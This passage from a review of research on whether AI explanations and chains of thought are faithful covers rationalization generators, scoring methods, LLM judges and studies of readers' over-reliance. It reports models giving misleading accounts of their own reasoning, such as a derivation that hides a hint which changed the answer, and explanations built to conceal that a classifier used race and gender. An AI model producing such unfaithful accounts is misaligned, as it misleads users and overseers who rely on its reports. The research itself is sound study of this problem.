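The program needs the earlier numbers to calculate 42, but they don't show the multiplications. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would work just as well but would mislead anyone who took the numbers literally.

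The example proves that useful text doesn't have to mean what it seems to mean, but it doesn't prove that language models use words in such a private way. Jia and Mu's results suggest that they often don't. When an altered step led to a wrong answer, the model's continuation tended to repeat words from that step, so the model seems to have used the false statement much as a reader would.

Levy and colleagues' distinction also helps explain how training affects written reasoning. Some developers reward a reasoning model only for its final answer. This puts less direct pressure on the model to write reasoning that pleases raters, but it doesn't require the reasoning to be informative either, because any text that helps the model reach the right answer is enough.

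Researchers often rely on chains of thought as explanations anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviewed 1,000 recent papers on the technique and found that about 21.7% explicitly depended on it for interpretability, so their methods or safety arguments would fail if the written reasoning were unfaithful. The review recommends checking faithfulness before relying on a chain of thought for interpretability, while continuing to use it for communication and monitoring.

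### The summaries that users read

Users may not see the original reasoning at all. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Extended thinking*, explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but that the Claude 4 models return a summary. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning doesn't receive it. The summary's first few lines are more detailed than the rest. Customers pay for all of the original reasoning, including the parts they can't read. *Building with extended thinking* says that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, returns no reasoning by default, though developers can request a summary.

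Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning and help prevent misuse. If the original reasoning was unfaithful, even an accurate summary of it can give a false account of the computation. The reasoning model never receives the summary, so it is always an after-the-fact account, even when the reasoning it summarizes helped produce the answer.

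## How the explanations were scored

Designers of rationalization generators have mostly scored them with perceived-quality measures. Some compare a generated sentence with sentences that people wrote, and others ask readers what they think of it. Neither uses information about how the decision system reached its output, so a generator's scores can rise without its explanations becoming more faithful.

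### Similarity to human text

The most common similarity score, BLEU, comes from machine translation. It counts how many of the generated text's words, and sequences of two, three and four words, also appear in a human reference text. If pₙ is the share of n-word sequences that match, then

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty for texts that are shorter than the reference.

Suppose a *Frogger* player said "I moved right to avoid the car" and a generator produces "I moved right to avoid the log". Six of the seven words match, as do five of the six two-word sequences, four of the five three-word sequences and three of the four four-word sequences. The generated sentence scores about 0.81 out of 1, although it names the wrong object. "Traffic was coming so I stepped aside" gives the right reason but scores zero, because it shares only the word "I" with the player's sentence.

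Other scores are less crude, though they still measure how close a text is to what a person said. METEOR also matches synonyms and different forms of a word, so "avoiding" can count as "avoid". CIDEr compares the text with several references and gives more weight to phrases rare in the dataset, so "log" counts for more than "I moved". BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a text against a reference.

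Using BLEU to compare a model's explanation with a human reference can reward the model for defending an answer it didn't give. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, describe a case in which the human label is A but the model predicts B. The human reference argues for A, so the model's explanation gets a higher BLEU score if it also argues for A.

Similarity isn't a reliable guide to readers' opinions either. Camburu and colleagues had rejected BLEU for e-SNLI because generated explanations scored about as well as human ones even though most were wrong. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to rate seven systems on the same dataset. They collected 4,000 ratings for each of four qualities, such as whether the explanation was correct. The systems' BLEU scores ranged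 from 18.84 to 29.01 out of 100, but raters did not score the top system significantly higher than the bottom one on any quality. The human-written explanations ranked in the lower half on all four. Either the systems wrote better explanations than the people who wrote the dataset, or the ratings were too noisy to separate them. Schuff and colleagues discarded 31% of responses because the workers had finished in under five minutes.

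### Agreement with a grammar

For the first *Frogger* generator, Ehsan and colleagues used BLEU less directly. They had trained the network on sentences from a grammar, so they could test whether it had learned when each grammar rule applied. For each test move, they calculated the BLEU score between the network's sentence and every sentence the grammar could produce, then found the rule that produced the highest-scoring match. They counted the network's sentence as accurate if the grammar had used the same rule for that move. They ran this test on three maps with different amounts of traffic and logs.

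| Share of the map filled with cars and logs | Network | Always using the most common rule | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.777 | 0.168 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 0.80 means the network gave the same kind of reason as the researchers' grammar for 80% of moves. It had clearly learned to do much more than repeat the most common reason. The figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers discarded sentences whose best BLEU score was below 0.7, and it is unclear from the paper whether they counted these as errors.

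Ehsan and colleagues concluded that the network could accurately generate rationalizations that describe the agent's behaviour. "Accurately" means that the sentence fits the board and the move. The test examples came from every possible move on each map, whether or not the agent would have made it, so the agent's reasons could not have affected the result.

### Three robots that behaved identically

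The second experiment in 2017 measured satisfaction. Ehsan and colleagues asked 53 people to imagine that they had to stay inside a protective dome and rely on robots to fetch their food. The participants watched videos of three robots crossing a redrawn *Frogger* board, some in which the robots succeeded and some in which they failed. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they expressed themselves:

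- The rationalizing robot used sentences from the trained network.
- The action-declaring robot announced its moves, for example "I will move right".
- The numerical robot displayed utility values and no words.

Participants ranked the robots by how satisfying their expressions were. The rationalizing robot received the most first places, the action-declaring robot the most second places and the numerical robot the most third places. The difference between each pair was statistically significant. People liked the rationalizing robot's explanations, personality and playfulness. One wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", and another that they could get into its mind. A few preferred the action-declaring robot because the rationalizing robot "talks too much".

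The robots behaved identically, so these rankings can't reflect how well they performed. The rankings don't reflect faithfulness either, since the only robot that displayed the kind of quantity an agent uses to choose its moves ranked last.

The alternatives were very unhelpful, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer unfaithful explanations. A bare announcement gives no reason, and few people could interpret a list of utility values. None of the robots gave a faithful reason in plain words, such as "I go right here because going left has usually ended in a crash", so it is unknown whether people would have liked a robot that did just as much.

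Ehsan and colleagues planned to add more and more errors to the rationalizations to find out how inaccurate they could become before people lost confidence. But people can only react to errors they notice, such as a mention of a car that isn't there. They would have no way to notice a false account of the agent's reasons.

### The 2019 ratings

For the second generator, Ehsan and colleagues showed each of 128 participants five videos of a frog making one move. Each move came with three rationales: one from the generator, one chosen at random from the players' recorded explanations, and an "exemplary" one that three researchers had picked from the recordings as the best for that move. Half of the participants saw the generator's focused-view rationales, and the other half saw its complete-view ones.

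Participants rated each rationale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on four statements:

- Confidence: it made them confident in the character's ability to do its task.
- Human-likeness: it looked as if a human had made it.
- Adequate justification: it adequately justified the action.
- Understandability: it helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Both versions of the generator scored much higher than the random explanations and lower than the exemplary ones. The random explanations were easy to beat because many of them described some other situation. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged this and said the comparison showed only that the generator's rationales weren't nonsense. The complete view scored higher than the focused view. Participants rated the exemplary explanations lower when they appeared next to complete-view rationales, so people were probably rating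 the three sentences against each other.

Human players had made the moves in the videos, so the rationales could not have helped participants understand an agent's reasons. The participants' ratings measured how well a sentence suited a move.

Participants' comments show that they gave higher ratings to rationales that described the scene correctly, showed awareness of danger or planned ahead. Many also compared the rationale with what they would have said. One asked, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" When judging human-likeness, some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others thought only a human could write without errors.

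### Which version people preferred

In a second study, 65 other people compared the two versions directly. They said which version gave them more confidence in the agent, and which they would want from a companion robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected. The answer counts for each question add up to 63, not 65.

| Question | Complete view | Focused view |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the agent | 48 | 15 |
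| After a failure | 46 | 17 |
| After unexpected behaviour | 45 | 18 |

People preferred the complete view because its rationales were more detailed and seemed to involve more planning. But these rationales could mention parts of the board outside the 7 by 7 window that the *Frogger* agent used. This may not have mattered for the moves in the study, because the human players could see the whole board. In explanations of the agent's own moves, though, such details would be made up, even if people found them convincing.

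Many participants assumed that the rationale described the robot's reasoning and that they could use it to repair the robot. One preferred the complete view after a failure because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". Another expected it to provide diagnostic information about the robot's thinking. It is sensible to want this from an explanation, but the generator can't provide it.

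Ehsan and colleagues list five limitations of their work:

1. The system isn't interactive.
2. The method of collecting explanations needs a game with natural pauses.
3. Participants used the system only once.
4. Larger environments might need much more data.
5. The ratings treat all mistakes as equally serious.

The list doesn't mention faithfulness.

The study was about perception, as the paper's title makes clear, so it didn't have to measure whether people's judgments were right. Its methods were reasonable for that purpose. The researchers compared several versions, asked people to explain their ratings and reported the criticisms. They also warn elsewhere in the paper that rationales need not reveal how the agent decides.

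This defence doesn't cover the design advice that Ehsan and colleagues drew from the results. They suggested that a companion robot could use short, focused rationales for everyday purposes and switch to the complete view, or a mixture, to communicate a failure. Perception alone can't justify that advice, because after a failure people want to know what went wrong, and the study didn't test whether they could learn that from either version.

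### Herman's argument about selection

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had already warned about researchers choosing explanations by how people react to them. Herman distinguishes a descriptive strategy, which makes an explanation as faithful to the model as its format allows, from a persuasive strategy, which gives up some faithfulness to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or ways of thinking. Persuasion in this sense can be harmless, as when researchers cut a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that a person can follow it.

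The danger comes from repeated selection:

1. People understand and trust explanations more when these match their expectations.
2. If researchers score methods by people's reactions, methods that match expectations will score higher.
3. The methods with the best scores are more likely to reach publication.
4. Other researchers build on the published methods and score the results in the same way.

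Over time, explanations will drift towards what readers already believe. This can happen without anyone intending it or knowing which features of a method earned its high score. When readers are wrong about a model, they will give higher ratings to explanations that make the same mistake. Herman calls this "implicit human cognitive bias".

Herman's paper contains no experiment, and its argument depends on expectations affecting ratings. The *Frogger* work fits that argument well. Participants gave higher ratings to reasons they would have given themselves, and the researchers wrote that users' perceptions directly influenced the generator's design. In just one round of ratings, participants favoured the version that could cite things the agent never used.

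Herman also compares explanation with machine translation. Translation researchers can tolerate this bias because they want a machine to translate as a person would. The *Frogger* project took both its network and BLEU from translation, but an explanation of why an agent made a move shouldn't be judged by how closely it matches what a person would say.

One of Herman's two remedies is to separate the work into stages. Researchers would first produce the most faithful explanation they could and measure its accuracy against the model, without involving human judges. They would then simplify it for readers, so they could measure how much accuracy each change lost. For *Frogger*, they would start from the Q-values and put them into plain words.

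The other remedy is to make the influence of readers' expectations explicit. Training would include the term

C · Σ (y_user(x) − y_expl(x))²

where y_user(x) is what the user expects for input x, y_expl(x) is what the explanation predicts, and C is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. The term grows as the explanation departs from the user's expectations. Researchers would at least know how much they were favouring agreement with the user. Herman admits that measuring people's expectations is expensive and that researchers would miss some of the relevant ones.

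In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) recommended scoring faithfulness and persuasiveness separately. They warned that pursuing satisfaction too far could produce explanations that persuade users instead of interpreting the system.

### Asking people to predict the system

Asking readers to predict what a system will do is a better test of whether an explanation conveys how the system works. Researchers call this simulatability. In forward simulation, a person predicts the system's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the system's output and an explanation, then predicts how the system would respond if the input changed.

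Asking readers to predict the agent's moves could expose a misleading *Frogger* rationale, such as one about wanting to be nearer the centre when the agent has learned to avoid the left edge. A reader who believes the rationale will expect the agent to step left when it is at the right edge. If the agent stays where it is, the prediction fails, even if the reader liked the explanation.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test with trained undergraduates and collected 2,166 responses. The students predicted the outputs of two classifiers, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They made predictions before and after receiving explanations, so the researchers could measure the improvement. Half of the classifiers' outputs were wrong, so students could not succeed just by giving the correct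 label.

The explanations came from five methods and were displays such as lists of influential words or similar past cases, not human-sounding rationales. Most of the methods produced no clear improvement. The clearest exception was LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points.

Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether they would get the counterfactual questions right. The estimated effect of raising a rating from 4 to 5 on the chance of a correct answer was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for the film reviews and between −2.6 and +5.3 for the income data. Hase and Bansal pointed out that this did not prove there was no relationship, and the ranges allow for a modest positive one.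 Still, the ratings would have given a designer little idea of which explanations helped.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found a similar gap when researchers varied how correct the explanations were. Its five rating questions correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with how well people predicted the AI (0.24 at most). As the explanations became less correct, the accuracy of people's predictions fell faster than their ratings. Ratings and predictions agreed only when the explanations were fully correct and participants could predict the AI accurately.

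### Explanations that give away the answer

Prediction tests can be misleading when the explanation is a sentence about a known output. If a model explains its answer with "you are likely to be exhausted", anyone can guess that it chose "exhaustion", even if the explanation is poor. Hase and colleagues call this leakage. Human explanations, such as those in e-SNLI, usually leak too.

Their score corrects for this with a simulator, a language model that tries to predict another model's output. For each example, the researchers check whether the simulator is right when it receives the input alone, the explanation alone, or both. The benefit of an explanation is

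(1 if right with both, otherwise 0) − (1 if right with the input alone, otherwise 0)

They average this separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't, and the mean of the two averages is the leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS. A negative score means the explanations made the simulator worse.

The table compares two generators that Hase and colleagues trained on e-SNLI. They differ only in whether the generator receives the predicted label.

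| Source of explanations | BLEU | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| Label-conditioned generator | 19.41 | 4.34 |
| Same design without the label | 19.54 | −15.83 |
| People | – | 4.31 |

The two generators had almost identical BLEU scores, but one helped the simulator about as much as human explanations did and the other misled it. Across all the systems, BLEU was not correlated with LAS. Crowdworkers' ratings also had little relation to LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

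The label-conditioned generator's success is a problem for using LAS to test faithfulness. It wrote reasons to fit a label it had been given, so they could help a simulator identify the label without describing how the model had chosen it. LAS does measure whether an explanation supports the model's actual output, which BLEU doesn't. Predicting the model's output when the input changes is a harder test, because a hint about the original answer is less useful.

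Researchers now apply that harder test to language models' explanations of their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes the procedure, in which people or language models predict a model's answer to a follow-up question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The researchers then compare the accuracy of the two sets of predictions.

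The results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations improved predictions for every model it evaluated, and that models' explanations of themselves carried information an outside observer didn't have. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two Qwen models with five simulators and found that the models' ordinary explanations did not improve predictions. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak simulators but hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The two papers' results may differ because of the kinds of questions used, so neither settles how useful such explanations are in general.

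The simulator can also introduce error. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model may make its prediction without using the explanation. A high score would then reflect information the simulator already had.

### Scoring joint decisions

Researchers can also measure whether explanations help a person and a system make better decisions together. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a person accepts 70 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, and reverses the rest. Together they get 70 + 12 = 82 right. Now suppose persuasive explanations lead the person to accept 78 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. The total is still 78 + 4 = 82.

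Acceptance has risen from 78 answers to 94, and a satisfaction survey might well show an improvement, but the decisions are no better. Decisions improve only if the explanations help the person tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations can do this without being faithful. For example, a sentence about a bird's red eye can help a birdwatcher catch a wrong label. Joint decisions therefore measure how useful explanations are, while prediction tests come closer to measuring what readers have learned about the system.

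### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models as judges. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (early 2025) found little research on whether language models could judge explanations of machine-learning models. Later work suggests that plausible explanations influence these judges much as one might expect them to influence people.

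In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 image-processing models as judges. Each judge received a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with the answer.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
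| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification was about as effective as arguments that used 41 persuasion techniques, including threats. The judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points and didn't show most of the effect.

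To separate willingness to accept from the ability to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory. Let W be the share of wrong answers a judge rejects and R the share of right answers it rejects. If z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

d′ = z(W) − z(R)  and  c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. Plain justifications lowered c by 0.39 on average, with no clear change in d′.

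The content of the explanation mattered. Generic text with no specific support made judges slightly less willing to accept answers, and an explanation written for a different question made them much less willing. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, though explanations did sway GPT-5.6 Luna on a separate dataset.

Other researchers have asked language models to judge the reasoning itself. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical one. Three models acting as judges detected the error 83% to 95% of the time when asked about that step. When given the whole solution, they identified the altered step in 56% to 68% of cases, and they also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. When the researchers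 deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges still gave the solutions a completeness score of about 3 out of 4.

Mittal and Arike use "faithfulness" to mean that the steps are valid and complete. A judge could assess both qualities perfectly and still be unable to tell whether the steps describe the computation that produced the answer.

The most encouraging result comes from *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026), which tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge on 1,303 chains of thought that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The score is how often the judge rated a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.782, higher than any of the automatic measures tested. One of those measures, which removed individual steps to check whether the answer changed, scored only 0.349, so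 it tended to rate faithful chains as more suspicious than unfaithful ones.

Of the unfaithful chains, 69% led to wrong answers, so flagging every chain with a wrong answer as unfaithful would have scored about 0.70. When Angdembay and colleagues separated the chains by whether the answer was right, the judge scored 0.830 on those with right answers and 0.679 on those with wrong ones. People also assigned the labels, so the score measures agreement with human judgement.

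In one of the researchers' examples, Llama 3.1 answered a mathematics question with E. When they added a hint pointing to the correct answer, B, the model wrote a sound derivation of B that did not mention the hint. A judge that received only the derivation would have had no sign that the hint had changed the answer.

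## How the explanations change readers' judgement

People usually read an explanation while deciding whether to accept an answer. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time and the reader has no other way to check its answers. Before reading the explanation, the reader should put the odds that an answer is right at 7 to 3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds after a convincing explanation:

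odds after = odds before × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

If the explanations convince the reader 80% of the time for right and wrong answers alike, the fraction is 1 and the odds that an answer is right stay at 7 to 3. The reader may feel much surer, but answers with convincing explanations are still wrong 30% of the time.

Now suppose the explanations convince readers for 80% of right answers and only 40% of wrong ones. The fraction is 2, so a convincing explanation raises the odds to 14 to 3, which is about an 82% chance that the answer is right. An unconvincing explanation is also useful, because it lowers the chance to about 44%.

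An explanation can help in this way without being faithful. If wrong answers are hard to defend, even a generator with no access to the decision system will write weaker arguments for them, and a reader may notice. But a label-conditioned generator learns to defend whatever label it receives, and preference training rewards arguments that people find convincing. The fraction approaches 1 as the generator gets better at defending wrong answers.

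A reader who doesn't allow for this will over-rely on the system, which means accepting its output when it is wrong. Average accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose an explanation leads people to accept an extra 10% of the right answers and an extra 10% of the wrong ones. If the system is right 70% of the time, every 100 answers will produce seven more good decisions and three more bad ones. Overall accuracy goes up, even though the explanation hasn't helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore have to measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones separately.

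### Clinicians reading chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, did this in a medical setting. They asked 85 doctors and medical students, who were trained in reading X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, to judge 80 chest X-rays each with the help of an AI system. For each image, the system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The system's advice was right for 70% of the images. Participants in the top fifth for accuracy earned double pay.

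Everyone judged 20 images in each of four conditions:

- the advice alone;
- the advice with a saliency map, a heat map of the image regions that mattered most to the classifier;
- the advice with a written explanation;
- the advice with both.

The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI model, but the same classifier supplied the advice in all four. The generator was trained on sentences from radiology reports that link a finding to its evidence in the image. It received the classifier's description of the image and the predicted finding, so it wrote reasons for a label the classifier had already chosen.

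Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues were careful to distinguish this from faithfulness.

Across all the images, average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants who had only the written explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who also had the map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who had only the map. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types of explanation.

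The effect also depended on whether the explanation was correct. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations into a less correct half and a more correct half, and named the four combinations:

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | "Revealing": mistakes in the explanation can expose the bad advice | "Misleading": with text, people were 10.1% more likely to agree than with no explanation |
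| Right advice | "Confusing": accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with maps and 5.7 points higher than with both | "Convincing": accuracy was high, especially with text |

The misleading cases are the most worrying. In one, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the air sacs of the lung and gave explanations that the radiologists had rated highly. A participant who checks such an explanation against the X-ray may find that everything in it is true and take this as support for the diagnosis, even though the same shadow can fit several diseases. Text explanations did well in the confusing cases for a similar reason, because participants tended to agree with the advice even when the explanation was poor, and the advice in those cases was right.

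Adding a map to the text helped when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, with more correct explanations for right advice and less correct ones for wrong advice. In these cases, participants who had both were 6.3 points more accurate than those with no explanation, 7.1 points more accurate than those with text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than those with maps alone. (Another passage in the paper puts the gain over no explanation at 4.3 points.) When the explanation and advice didn't match, maps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and the combination lowered it by 3.9, which was not quite statistically significant. A map is therefore only a partial remedy, since a designer can't count on explanations being poor whenever the advice is wrong.

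Participants did not notice which explanations helped them. They ranked the version with text first on average and the version with maps last, below having no explanation. They also thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two gave equally accurate advice. A developer who followed these preferences would have chosen text alone, the version that led to the most over-reliance.

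The differences are moderate, and participants worked online, not in a clinic. The researchers also selected images to include plenty of examples at every level of explanation correctness, so the study can't show how often misleading cases would arise in a hospital. Specialists might do better. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning behind them. But doctors who aren't radiologists are among the people most likely to want such a system, which is why Kayser and colleagues recruited them.

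### Explanations with no content

An explanation can win people over even if it contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people about to use a photocopier to let someone else go first. When the request was small, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, although everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. When the request was larger, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

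In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea with an app that recommended meals. In their small laboratory study, empty explanations, which they called "placebic", produced about as much trust as real ones.

An empty explanation is the same for right and wrong answers, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and any trust the explanation adds is unwarranted. Ehsan and Riedl (2021) cite both studies in *Explainability Pitfalls* and conclude from Langer's work that people are likely to accept an explanation without conscious attention if nothing requires them to think hard.

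The clinicians in the X-ray study had a financial reason to be careful, and they took about seven seconds longer per image with text than with no explanation. They still agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with text alone than when it came with a map. The larger request at the photocopier suggests that people pay more attention when the stakes are higher, but reading an explanation carefully may not be enough if the mistake isn't visible in it.

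### Explanations built to win misplaced trust

A developer could also choose an explanation because it hides what users would object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built an example for bail decisions, in which a judge estimates whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime if released. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a prediction system should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the system to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

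Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They wrote three explanations of it, each a set of if-then rules that reproduced nearly all of its predictions. Forty-one of the original students took part in the main study. Each read either the classifier's actual rules or one of the explanations, then said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

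| What the student read | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Agreement with the classifier | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. The students' comments confirmed that they had mainly looked for race and gender. The researchers had even warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

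The deception works because facts about people are correlated. If two facts, A and B, always occur together, an explanation that mentions only B will agree in every case with a classifier that uses only A. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that a misleading explanation can match a classifier's predictions perfectly in this way. In practice the match only has to be close, and the explanation can mention something like a postcode instead of race.

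This is also a problem for tests in which readers predict a system's output. A student who applied the third explanation to ordinary defendants would predict the classifier correctly about 98% of the time but would be wrong about what mattered most to them. The test would expose the deception only if it changed a defendant's race and left everything else the same. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried a version of this. They let the six remaining students explore different explanations of the classifier, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six trusted it.

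These explanations were rules, not human-sounding rationales, and the researchers designed them to mislead. But a rationalization generator could have the same effect without anyone intending it. People who explain bail decisions in writing will rarely give race as their reason, even when it influenced them. A generator trained on their explanations would learn to give reasons such as missed court dates, regardless of what the classifier had used.

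### Trust in numbers and pictures

Ehsan and Riedl call harms of this kind explainability pitfalls. They define these as negative effects of AI explanations that the designers neither intended nor anticipated, such as misplaced trust or overestimating what the system can do. They contrast pitfalls with dark patterns, which are designs that deliberately trick users. However, someone who knows about a pitfall can exploit it on purpose.

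Their main example is a later study by Ehsan and other colleagues. As in the first *Frogger* experiment, participants watched three robots that behaved identically but communicated differently. This time the robots crossed a field of rolling boulders and flowing lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. One robot justified its actions in words, one used words but gave no justification, and one displayed only its Q-values for the current state. Participants didn't know what the numbers were or which action each belonged to.

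People with and without a background in AI both put unwarranted faith in these numbers, but for different reasons. Those with a background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking. They judged the robot more intelligent even though they found it the hardest to understand, and one participant said that maths had "an aura of intelligence". Many also expected to use the numbers later, perhaps to diagnose a fault. Ehsan and Riedl point out that the numbers couldn't have helped much with this, because a Q-value ranks an action without showing why.

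People without a background in AI reached the same conclusion for the opposite reason. They couldn't understand the numbers at all, and assumed that something so cryptic must come from an intelligent machine.

In the 2017 experiment, the robot that displayed numbers had ranked last for satisfaction. The two results are compatible, because people can dislike an explanation and still be impressed by it. The later result also suggests that faithful explanations won't prevent misplaced trust unless people can understand them. The Q-values were the quantities the agent actually used, but people still drew conclusions from them that the values didn't support.

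Visual explanations can have the same effect. In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested four kinds on nearly 1,000 people. Some of the explanations were heat maps, and others matched parts of a photograph to similar patches from the training images. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In a harder task, they saw four predictions for one image, each with its explanation but with the class name hidden, and had to pick the correct one. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

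Even so, participants preferred a model with explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

Explanations other than fluent text can therefore also lead readers to misplace their trust. But the X-ray study suggests that text can cause more misplaced trust than a saliency map, at least among readers who can follow a medical argument but don't know enough to refute it.

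### Language models' reasons for right and wrong answers

Since 2025, several experiments have tested how language models' explanations affect people's judgement. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, drawn from a set of 12. Every question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, and half the answers were wrong. Each answer was shown with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers generated the explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend, right or wrong, so these explanations were also label-conditioned.

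| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw no explanation agreed with wrong answers more than right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so these ratings were essentially no help in telling which answers were right. Explanations also made people less curious. When the answer was wrong, the share who said they were likely to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%.

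Sources worked better. They raised readers' agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. A source gives the reader something to check outside the explanation, though people clicked the links less than 30% of the time.

People also relied less on wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. This protection depends on the generator making such mistakes, and Wen and colleagues had found that preference training made a model's arguments more consistent, even when they supported a wrong answer.

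The questions in that study were about facts that a person could look up. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave secondary-school graduates problems they could not solve themselves, taken from the science and mathematics sections of the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The answers came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement. The last column of the table shows the share of right answers that participants accepted divided by the share of wrong answers they accepted. This is the fraction in Bayes' rule, with "accepted" in place of "convincing".

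| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

If these fractions held for a system that is right 70% of the time, the answers readers accepted would be right 72% of the time with no explanation, 75% with an argument for the answer, and 77% with arguments for and against it. All three figures are below the 82% in the earlier example.

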